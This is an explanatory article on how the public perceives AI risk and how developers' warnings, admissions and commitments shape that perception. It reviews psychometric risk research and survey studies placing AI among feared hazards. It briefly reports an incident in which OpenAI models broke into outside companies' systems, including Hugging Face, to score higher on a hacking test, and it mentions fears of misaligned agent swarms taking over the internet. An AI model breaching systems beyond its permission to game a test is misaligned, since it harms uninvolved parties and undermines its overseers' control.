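# How the public perceives AI risk, and how AI developers' statements about risk shape that perception

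## What developers have said about AI risk, and how public reaction is measured

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how dangerous something is, which may differ from the harm that experts estimate. Artificial intelligence (AI) is unusual because many of the best-known warnings about it come from the companies that build it. The leading developers, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google, sell AI to businesses and the public, yet their leaders have said it could put large numbers of people out of work or even cause human extinction. Most people cannot check these claims themselves, so they also have to judge the speakers, who have a great deal of money at stake. The public's reaction matters because the legislators who decide how far to regulate developers answer to voters.

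### Warnings, admissions and commitments

Anything a developer says in public about the dangers of its technology counts as a risk statement. The term covers three rather different acts.

A warning is about what AI in general may do in the future. On 26 January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 38-page essay on the dangers of superhuman intelligence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summed up its warning as a "real danger" that such intelligence will do civilization-level damage unless people step in quickly.

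An admission is a developer's statement about a fault, incident or limit of its own systems. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a test of their hacking skills. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (30 July 2026).

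On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment to self-restraint, which no law requires. Its terms include "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight among them. In practice the companies police themselves, though President Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

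Listeners have different reasons to believe a warning, an admission and a commitment. A speaker risks little by warning about AI in general, and nobody can check the warning for years. An admission is about something that has already happened, often something the company would prefer to keep quiet, though a company may also admit what journalists or victims were about to publish anyway. Outsiders can check later whether a company kept a commitment, if they get access.

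Real statements tend to mix the three. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that set off the slowdown debate in September, Amodei warned that rogue AI agents might take over the internet, admitted that incidents had happened at Anthropic too, and committed the company to giving outside evaluators access. If a reader trusts Anthropic more after reading the essay, it is hard to know which part increased that trust.

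Some risk statements are also mandatory. In the leaked prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu notes, and also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies that sell shares to the American public have to disclose material risks, so the statement is weak evidence of how frank Anthropic would be if it could stay silent.

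### From the extinction statement to the summer of 2026

AI developers were warning about risk before they released their products. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*.

Developers' warnings about AI risk reached a mass audience on 30 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. It read in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranked that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the signatories, along with the prize-winning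 scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Amodei also signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories, including executives, researchers and engineers. The statement contained no probability, date or proposal, which probably helped so many rivals to sign it.

Within two months, on 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the Biden White House, with no penalty for breaking them. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to protect the models from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

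In 2025, developers' warnings shifted for a while from extinction to jobs. Amodei said in May that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Extinction was still discussed (Musk had put the chance of "annihilation" at 20% in February), but people can compare a forecast about office jobs with their own working lives.

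The forecasts also made Amodei himself a subject of dispute. Fortune (2025) reported his response to a claim, attributed to Nvidia head Jensen Huang among others, that he thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard".

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. In September, an Anthropic employee resigned and wrote that industry leaders were "gambling with our lives". This was only days before the chief executives publicly supported slowing AI development, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's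 Call to Slow AI Development*.

### The call of 12 September 2026

Amodei published his 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. Musk endorsed it within about an hour, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow the growth of AI capabilities. The first was recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had sped up progress drastically since about the summer and could become too fast for humans to control. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He granted that it did little damage, but said a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could have been catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He said he had not asked for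 a slowdown earlier because the models in 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them, so extra time would have been of little use.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could verify its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally. Amodei does not use "pacing" to mean halting training or technical progress.

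The other three backed the direction, but their support beyond that was limited. Altman went furthest. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators. Altman also said that progress would stay rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct and that "the details need working through". Musk said only, "Dario is right." Four days later, Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, surveyed the industry's positions and named only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to embedded evaluators.

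They also disagreed about who should check new models. Hassabis had proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Musk preferred to give competitors a week or two to examine each new model, since they understand the technology and have a motive to find faults. He doubted that government officials could judge a release. Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the embedded evaluators but objected to leaving control with "a handful of entities".

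Rivals who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver (chatbot subscribers sued over the call within a week). OpenAI had said days earlier that it would work with other developers with or without government support.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to the coordination itself. He wrote that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and faces heavy liability if it does not. He pointed out that Meta had held back its own Muse agent for several months without asking anyone else to wait, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Huang of Nvidia went further, saying that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*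 that Huang had earlier advised AI companies to "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells the chips these companies use, so the objectors also have a stake.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that slowing down would let China catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that if they didn't, the call to slow down was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape the rules in their own favour.

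Anthropic has since done a little of what Sacks demanded. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Only Anthropic knows what its schedule would otherwise have been. The same day, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Altman called for limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass people.

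### Four ways the public might react

Developers themselves say they hope that risk statements raise trust. The reasoning is that a company looks honest when it is willing to speak against its own product. Altman said slowing down would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly, in a Bloomberg story that Deccan Chronicle published as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

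The same statements may raise concern about the technology, because people who had never thought about rogue agents now hear about them from a developer, who can be expected to understand them.

A risk statement might also weaken demand for regulation, because a law can look less urgent if companies have recognized the danger and promised to deal with it. Berkowitz suspected that the September call, made 52 days before the midterm elections, had this kind of purpose, since publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Amodei's request for legislation doesn't fit easily with that suspicion, though even a request for laws can lead an audience to conclude that the companies are handling the problem.

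People may instead dismiss the warnings as marketing, since saying that AI could end the world implies that it is very powerful, and so perhaps worth buying. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay read in part as "a positioning statement", and Landymore compared Altman's worries about the speed of AI to a headline from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. But journalists read such statements for a living, so their reactions are poor evidence of whether the wider public thinks the warnings are sincere.

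Several of these effects can occur together, even in one person, who may come to think better of Anthropic and worse of AI. They can also cancel out. For example, a warning might increase support for regulation by making people more afraid, but reduce it by making them trust the company more. A researcher who asks only about regulation may then find no change, even though both fear and trust increased. Similarly, if a fifth of the audience trusts the company more and another fifth trusts it less by the same amount, average trust stays the same.

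### What polls and experiments can show

A single poll measures the share of people who choose a particular answer to a question worded a particular way at a particular time. It can show that most people are worried, but not that a developer's warning worried them. Even if people who have heard the warnings are more worried than others, the reason may be that worried people follow news about AI more closely.

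A repeated poll measures change by asking the same question of new samples, or of the same people again, but the cause of any change is hard to identify. If concern about AI rose between a poll in August 2026 and another in early October, the polls alone would not show which of the events in between, if any, caused the rise. Those events included a resignation in protest, the call for a slowdown, the White House accord, an election campaign and a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings.

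A survey experiment deals with this by randomly assigning participants to groups. Researchers show one group a warning and another a neutral text or nothing, then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the text.

Experiments that show people warnings about AI risk are somewhat artificial. Participants read a warning they might have scrolled past at home, and they usually answer minutes later, so the results are little evidence of what they will think a month later. By late 2026, many participants will also have seen such warnings before, so the experiment will measure the effect of one more warning, which may be much smaller than the effect of the first.

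Survey results also depend on who answers. For a probability sample, researchers recruit at random from the population, for instance by writing to randomly drawn home addresses, so that practically everyone has a known chance of being selected. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up, often to earn small payments online. Pollsters weight the panel's answers to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting corrects only for the traits they measure. People who take online surveys for money may well be more comfortable with AI than their neighbours of the same age and schooling. Such a difference would distort an estimate of how many people fear AI more than it would distort an experiment, because the comparison between randomly assigned groups remains fair within the panel. The effect found in the experiment may, however, differ in size among people outside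 the panel.

Even a perfect random sample misses the true figure by some amount through luck, and the margin of error describes how large that miss is likely to be. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 50% of 1,000 respondents say they are worried, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points either way. A range calculated like this will contain the true share in about 95 of 100 such polls.

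A difference between two poll results is less certain than either result alone, because both carry sampling error. With two polls of 1,000 people each, the margin of error on the change is about 4.4 points, so a rise in worry from 50% to 53% could easily be noise. If an experiment splits one sample of 1,000 into two groups of 500, the margin on the difference grows to about 6.2 points, and the experiment could miss a modest effect.

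The margin-of-error formula assumes random sampling, so the margins that pollsters publish for opt-in panels also depend on weighting having removed the bias. The formula leaves out errors caused by question wording. A respondent who agrees that AI development should "slow down" may mean Altman's version, in which progress stays rapid, or a complete stop, and a larger sample would not show which one the respondent meant.

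## How people judge hazards: dread and the unknown

The number of people a technology kills is a poor guide to how much the public fears it. In the 1970s engineers calculated that nuclear reactors caused very few deaths, yet many Americans feared them more than cars, which killed tens of thousands of people a year. To explain such differences, psychologists developed the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the few dimensions behind the ratings.

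### From accident statistics to questionnaires

The paradigm began as a response to Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who tried in 1969 to work out from existing statistics how much risk society accepts. For each activity, he estimated the deaths per person per hour of exposure and compared them with the benefit in dollars. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. He also thought acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

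Starr assumed that society had arrived, by trial and error, at risks people are content with. But people may use a dangerous product because they don't know it is dangerous, or because they have no alternative. Otway and Cohen (1975) noted in *Revealed Preferences*, a comment on Starr's work, that psychometric surveys offered another way to find out a society's preferences.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) directly asked Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, surgery, food colouring and skiing. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the tasks in detail and reports a 2013 repeat of the study with 75 Americans recruited online.

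Some participants judged each item's risk of death and others its benefit to society. They put the 30 items in order, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that an item twice as risky got 20. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Finally, they rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
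- whether death comes immediately or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far skill or care can prevent death or serious injury
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction"
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers averaged the ratings over all participants, which gave a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each scale. Many of the columns were correlated. For example, hazards that seemed new also tended to seem poorly understood. Factor analysis is a statistical method that replaces correlated columns with a smaller number of dimensions, called factors.

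### A worked example

Suppose people have rated four hazards on four scales, with 7 always the most alarming rating. The average ratings below are invented.

| Hazard | Kills many at once | Gut dread | New | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered viruses | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Nerve gas | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| A new sweetener | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Wood stoves | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each column has a mean of 4. Subtracting the mean turns the first column into 3, 2, −2, −3 and the second into 2, 3, −3, −2. The correlation between them is the sum of the products of each row (6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24) divided by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares (√(26 × 26) = 26). The result is 0.92, so people dread the hazards that kill many at once. The same calculation gives 0.80 for "new" and "unknown to science". A scale made from the first pair of columns and one made from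 the second pair correlate at only 0.19 or −0.19.

The four columns therefore contain roughly two pieces of information. A principal components analysis, the kind of factor analysis that Fox-Glassman and Weber ran, standardizes the scales so that they are comparable, then finds the weighted sum that accounts for the most variation. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of the remaining variation. In this example, the first sum, or factor, accounts for 48% of the variation and the second for 47%.

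A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor. "Kills many at once" and "gut dread" both load 0.98 on the first factor, and the other two scales load zero. On the second factor, "new" and "unknown to science" both load 0.95, while the first pair load 0.20 and −0.20. A researcher has to name the factors from their loadings, and might call the first something like dread and the second something like unfamiliarity.

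Each hazard also gets a score on each factor, which gives it a position on a map. Engineered viruses score high on both dread and the unknown, and wood stoves score low on both. Nerve gas scores high only on dread, and the sweetener scores high only on the unknown.

### The two-factor map

Real ratings don't separate neatly into dread and the unknown. In the 1978 data, the first factor accounted for 59% of the variation and the second for 21%. The likelihood of death loaded 0.91 on the second factor, but the dread scale loaded on both, at 0.67 on the first and 0.60 on the second. Fischhoff and colleagues named the factors "Technological Risk" and "Severity". The names "dread" and "unknown" came with later studies, which used more hazards and more scales.

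Paul Slovic's 1987 *Science* review, *Perception of Risk*, describes the standard version of this two-factor model. The dread factor covers catastrophic potential, lack of control, fatal consequences, fear, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Hazards rate high on the unknown factor when people see them as new, hard to observe, delayed in effect and poorly understood by science. In these studies, nuclear power rated high on both factors, while alcohol and downhill skiing rated low on both.

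The general pattern has lasted. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the ranking of the 30 hazards by perceived risk in 2013 correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking. Two factors again explained most of the variation in the nine scales, though more evenly (47% and 37%), and lack of control was now clearly part of the dread factor.

Individual hazards can move on the map, however. Nuclear power stood out on both factors in 1978. In 2013 it was still among the most dreaded of the 30 hazards, but it ranked only tenth on the unknown factor. It seems to have become familiar without becoming much less frightening, although Fox-Glassman and Weber treat such shifts as rough estimates because they had only 75 participants.

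### What the dread factor predicts

Slovic reported that the higher a hazard scores on the dread factor, the riskier people think it is, the more they want its risk reduced, and the more they favour strict regulation. Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks explained perceived risk less well. In the 1978 study, perceived risk correlated at 0.64 with a hazard's average dread rating but at only 0.08 with its voluntariness.

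The unknown factor is a less reliable guide to perceived risk. In the 2013 data, Fox-Glassman and Weber predicted perceived risk from the two factors together and explained 60% of the differences between hazards. Perceived risk was higher for more dreaded hazards and lower, by about the same amount, for less known ones. For example, participants thought that the people exposed to food colouring knew little about its risks, yet they rated it among the least risky items. They rated handguns the riskiest, although they thought people understood those risks well. A technology therefore does not necessarily frighten people just because it is new.

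The link between perceived risk and the wish for regulation is also less certain than Slovic's summary suggests. Participants in both studies read that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action, such as legislation. In 1978, they tended to want larger safety improvements for the hazards they judged riskier, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, neither distinguishable from zero. But some of the 2013 answers are hard to believe. One group's average implied that skiing needed to be 12 times safer and handguns hardly safer at all. The 2013 study is therefore weak evidence that the link has disappeared, but it is a reason to ask people about regulation separately instead of inferring their views from how worried they are.

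### Why lay people and experts disagreed about nuclear power

In Slovic's best-known comparison, League members and college students each ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards. A group of 15 professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first.

Lay people judged risk by more than the number of deaths in an average year. In *Facts and Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that the League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of average annual deaths of any hazard on the list. They still considered it the riskiest, largely because they could imagine a disastrous year. The experts' rankings closely followed the estimated annual deaths.

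The two groups were using the word "risk" differently. An average year can leave out rare disasters, since a reactor with a tiny chance of a very large accident can have an excellent record for decades. But dread doesn't measure the chance of that accident, so strong public fear is poor evidence that experts have underestimated it.

The contrast between emotional lay people and objective experts may also be too simple. Sjöberg (2006) treats the idea that experts are objective as part of the received view he criticizes in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*. Fifteen risk assessors are too few to show how experts in general think.

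### Accidents as signals

Slovic used the idea of a "signal" to explain why some accidents cause far more alarm than their death tolls would suggest. An accident has a high signal value if people take it as evidence that more accidents, perhaps much worse ones, are likely. A train crash may kill dozens of people and change few opinions about trains, because most people think they already understand the risks. But a minor accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause widespread alarm, because it suggests that the operators don't understand or control what they are doing.

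His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Nobody died in the accident, and scientists expected few if any later cancer deaths. But it led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power, and it imposed large costs on companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Signal value tends to be greatest for hazards high on both factors, so a company or regulator that counts only the direct damage will badly underestimate the reaction. (How alarm then spreads through the media and institutions is the subject of a related theory, the social amplification of risk.)

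Amodei treated the Hugging Face break-in as a signal of this kind when he called for a slowdown.

### The affect heuristic

People can also judge a hazard by their general feeling about it, without considering its qualities one by one. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic and colleagues distinguish "risk as analysis", which relies on logic and evidence, from "risk as feelings", the fast and intuitive reaction to danger. The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut based on such a reaction. A person who likes a technology tends to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and a person who dislikes it tends to do the opposite.

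This leads people to judge risk and benefit as inversely related, though there is no good reason to expect that they actually are. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that society tends to ban things that are very dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain should mostly be useful. They ran two experiments to test whether feelings produce the inverse relation in people's judgments.

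In the first study, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Half had unlimited time. The others had 5.2 seconds per item, with an on-screen countdown, which should have made them rely less on analysis and more on feelings. For each item, the researchers correlated the participants' risk and benefit ratings. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

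The time pressure was mild. The hurried students spent about 4.4 seconds on each risk rating and the others about 5.5, based on the totals Finucane and colleagues report. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation across items for each student, the average was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others, and the difference was only borderline significant. The result fits the affect heuristic, but the sample was small and the size of the effect depends a good deal on how one calculates it.

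In the second experiment, students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to texts saying that the risk was high or low, or that the benefit was high or low. No text discussed both risks and benefits.

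The text on nuclear safety described the industry's accident record and the federal inspectors at every plant. It lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the students had learned nothing new about benefits. In 10 of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the average rating of whichever quality the text left out, risk or benefit, moved in the direction the affect heuristic predicts.

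Individual students' ratings were much less predictable. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. Finucane and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment rules out deliberate reasoning. A student might infer that the government would not station inspectors at every plant unless nuclear power was worth the effort.

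The inverse relation also depends on which hazards researchers choose. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no correlation between average perceived risk and average perceived benefit across their 30 items, perhaps because the list included fire fighting and police work, which people consider both dangerous and valuable. The second experiment is better evidence, since researchers changed one judgement and observed the effect on the other. If the same thing happens with AI, a developer could reduce people's worry by talking only about medical benefits, and a warning about catastrophe could make AI seem less useful.

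### How averaging inflates the results

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, of the Stockholm School of Economics, has been the paradigm's most persistent critic. He argues that its researchers have kept using a misleading method, analysing averages across people instead of each person's answers. He also argues that the factors leave most of the variation in individuals' judgements unexplained.

A simple calculation shows how averaging can inflate a correlation. Suppose that a person's ratings of hazards on two scales both reflect one quality that everyone sees alike, with a variance of 1 across hazards. Each rating also contains a personal element with a variance of 3, which is unrelated to everything else. In one person's ratings, the correlation between the scales is then

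1/(1 + 3) = 0.25,

and one scale explains about 6% of the variance in the other (0.25 squared). Averaging over *n* people divides the variance of the personal element by *n*, so the correlation becomes

1/(1 + 3/*n*).

With 100 people, the correlation is 0.97, and one scale explains 94% of the variance in the other, even though each person's answers are as weakly correlated as before.

Averaging usefully removes the personal element in ratings if it is just careless clicking, but it can also hide real disagreement. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, found some real disagreement when they interviewed 131 people in Norfolk, England, about 13 risks. Accidents in the home averaged 3.0 on a five-point scale of involuntariness, the midpoint, although 41 people had called the risk voluntary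 and 38 had called it involuntary.

Marris and colleagues analysed the same answers both as averages across people and at the level of individuals. In the averages, the more unfair people considered a risk, the less acceptable they found it, with a correlation of 0.78. Among individuals, this relation held for only 4 of the 13 risks. The averages also showed a strong relation between how much the exposed people knew about a risk and how many injuries it was thought to cause, but among individuals this disappeared for all 13. Focus groups suggested that this was because participants understood "lack of knowledge" differently. Some took it to mean blissful ignorance, others took it to mean a lack of control, and some thought powerful people were hiding the facts.

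Using all nine scales together, Marris and colleagues explained 14% to 50% of the variance in individual judgements for every risk except war. The figure depended on the risk and on how they defined "risky". They cite a German study by Schütz and colleagues (1995), in which the range was 21% to 57% for 408 people's judgements of risk to themselves. These figures are respectable for a questionnaire, but much lower than the averages suggest.

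Sjöberg judges numbers like these more harshly. In *Are Received Risk Perception Models Alive and Well?* (2002), he complained that two recent papers had again found low explained variance and drawn optimistic conclusions anyway. He also thinks the standard scales omit important qualities. In *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (2000), he studied fear of nuclear waste and of a Chernobyl-like disaster. The belief that a technology tampers with nature predicted perceived risk much better than the traditional scales did, and the scales added little or no predictive power once that belief was taken into account.

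Defenders of the paradigm reply that when the critics switched from averaged to individual answers, they also changed the question. The original studies examined why people consider nuclear power riskier than bicycles, while most studies of individual answers have examined why one person considers nuclear power riskier than another person does. Even without averaging, the factors might explain differences between hazards well and differences between people poorly.

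Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, studied environmental hazards and separated the effect of no longer averaging from the effect of comparing people instead of hazards. Fischhoff, who led the 1978 study, also worked on this one. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, then did the same with more traditional hazards in Santiago, Chile. They found that each change makes the factors explain less, the first as Sjöberg says, and that the two effects were about equal in size. As a compromise, they suggest drawing one map of hazards from the averages and then relating each person's judgements of risk to it.

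This reply seems right, but it limits what the map can be used for. The map helps explain why a population fears one technology more than another, but it is much less useful for predicting who in that population will be afraid. A high average dread score also doesn't show that most people feel dread.

More recent work also casts doubt on whether there are exactly two factors. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. The nine traditional scales predicted 81.8% of the variance in average perceived risk. That share is high, but it doesn't answer Sjöberg's objection because it comes from an analysis of averages. Most of the predictive power came from a single dimension close to dread, which correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. The second dimension explained only slightly more of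 the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth, and newness and being unknown were not clearly separate from dread. Adding data on which words people associate with each risk raised the share of variance predicted to 91.0%.

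## Where AI falls among the hazards people fear

AI seems to belong near nuclear power on the map of hazards because it is new, hard to understand and, according to its developers, possibly catastrophic. Researchers often put it there on theoretical grounds. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026), which relates worries about AI to worries about road safety, cites earlier work to describe AI as typically novel and perceived as hard to control. Fewer researchers have asked people to rate AI on the psychometric scales. Their results suggest that people find AI unfamiliar, but that how much they fear it depends heavily on which AI they have in mind.

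### The Basel Risk Norms

Hussain and colleagues collected the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, from English speakers on Prolific, an online panel. One group of 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 of the items were, from −100 to 100. A second group of 2,360 each rated 20 items from 1 to 7 on the same nine qualities as in the 1978 study. A typical item therefore received about 150 risk ratings and 47 ratings on each quality.

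"Artificial intelligence" was one of the items. The article is about what predicts ratings in general and doesn't discuss AI's position, which is in the data that Hussain and colleagues made public. Data collection ended on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so that position is now a historical baseline. Participants saw only the words "artificial intelligence", with no description of what the AI could do. Repeating the same questions today would show whether AI's position has since moved closer to that of nuclear power.

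### Seven digital hazards in Italy

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology (IT). The survey defined generative AI as AI that produces human-like text, images or video, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Participants rated the overall risk of seven digital hazards from 1 to 7, then rated each hazard on nine more scales. The researchers averaged five of these scales (control, number of people exposed, terror, fatality and voluntariness) into a "dread" score and the other four (delay, newness, and whether workers and experts know the risk) into an "unknown" score.

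| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login or card details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Carbone and colleagues place generative AI in the corner of their map where dread and the unknown are both high. It clearly belongs on the unknown side, where it scored almost a full point above the next hazard. The evidence for high dread is weaker, because AI ranked only fourth of seven on dread, not far above the scale's midpoint of 4. The study also included nothing like nuclear power or nerve gas, so it can't show how AI compares with the classic dreaded hazards.

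Participants considered generative AI less risky than everything else they rated except browsing the internet. The descriptions they read probably explain part of this. The one for phishing mentioned criminals and ransom demands, while the one for generative AI mentioned no harm.

People who dreaded generative AI more also thought it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards. How unknown they rated it was practically unrelated to how risky they thought it was (−0.05). These correlations compare individuals, so averaging across people has not inflated them, but dread accounts for only about 22% of the variation in perceived risk. As in the 2013 ratings of 30 hazards, unfamiliarity alone did not make something seem dangerous.

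Worries about AI may also be partly separate from older worries about computers. In *Revalidation of the Cyber Fear and Paranoia Scale*, a survey of 433 adults, concerns about AI and digital dependence formed a separate factor from general distrust of technology.

### Seventy-one things AI might do

The psychometric studies have people rate AI once on many scales. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) instead had 1,100 Germans rate many statements about what AI will do within ten years on a few scales. The researchers drew the participants from an online panel and matched them to the population on traits such as age, gender and education. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements on how likely the outcome was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was and how positive it was overall. Each statement received about 230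 sets of ratings. The results run from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

| In ten years, AI … | Likely | Risk | Benefit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| administers justice | −29 | 65 | −26 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
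| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 39 | 2 | 29 | 18 |

The average statement scored 35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 overall. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of statements may have made the results gloomier, since many of the statements describe something bad.

Of the 71 statements, loss of control ranked eighth for perceived risk. The destruction of humanity ranked 28th, below AI writing the news, which is strange if "risk" means how bad the outcome would be. Participants may have rated it lower because they thought it unlikely, but across all the statements likelihood and risk were nearly unrelated (correlation 0.15). Whatever the reason, ratings of "risk" are clearly not a good substitute for ratings of dread.

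Brauner and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how much each of several ratings contributes when the others stay the same, to explain the overall evaluations. The weight was −0.504 for risk and +0.710 for benefit. All the ratings use the same scale, so the weights are easy to read. If two statements were equally useful but one seemed 10 points riskier, its overall evaluation was about 5 points lower. If they were equally risky but one seemed 10 points more useful, its evaluation was about 7 points higher. (In a version that also allows risk and benefit to interact, the weights are −0.490 and +0.672.)

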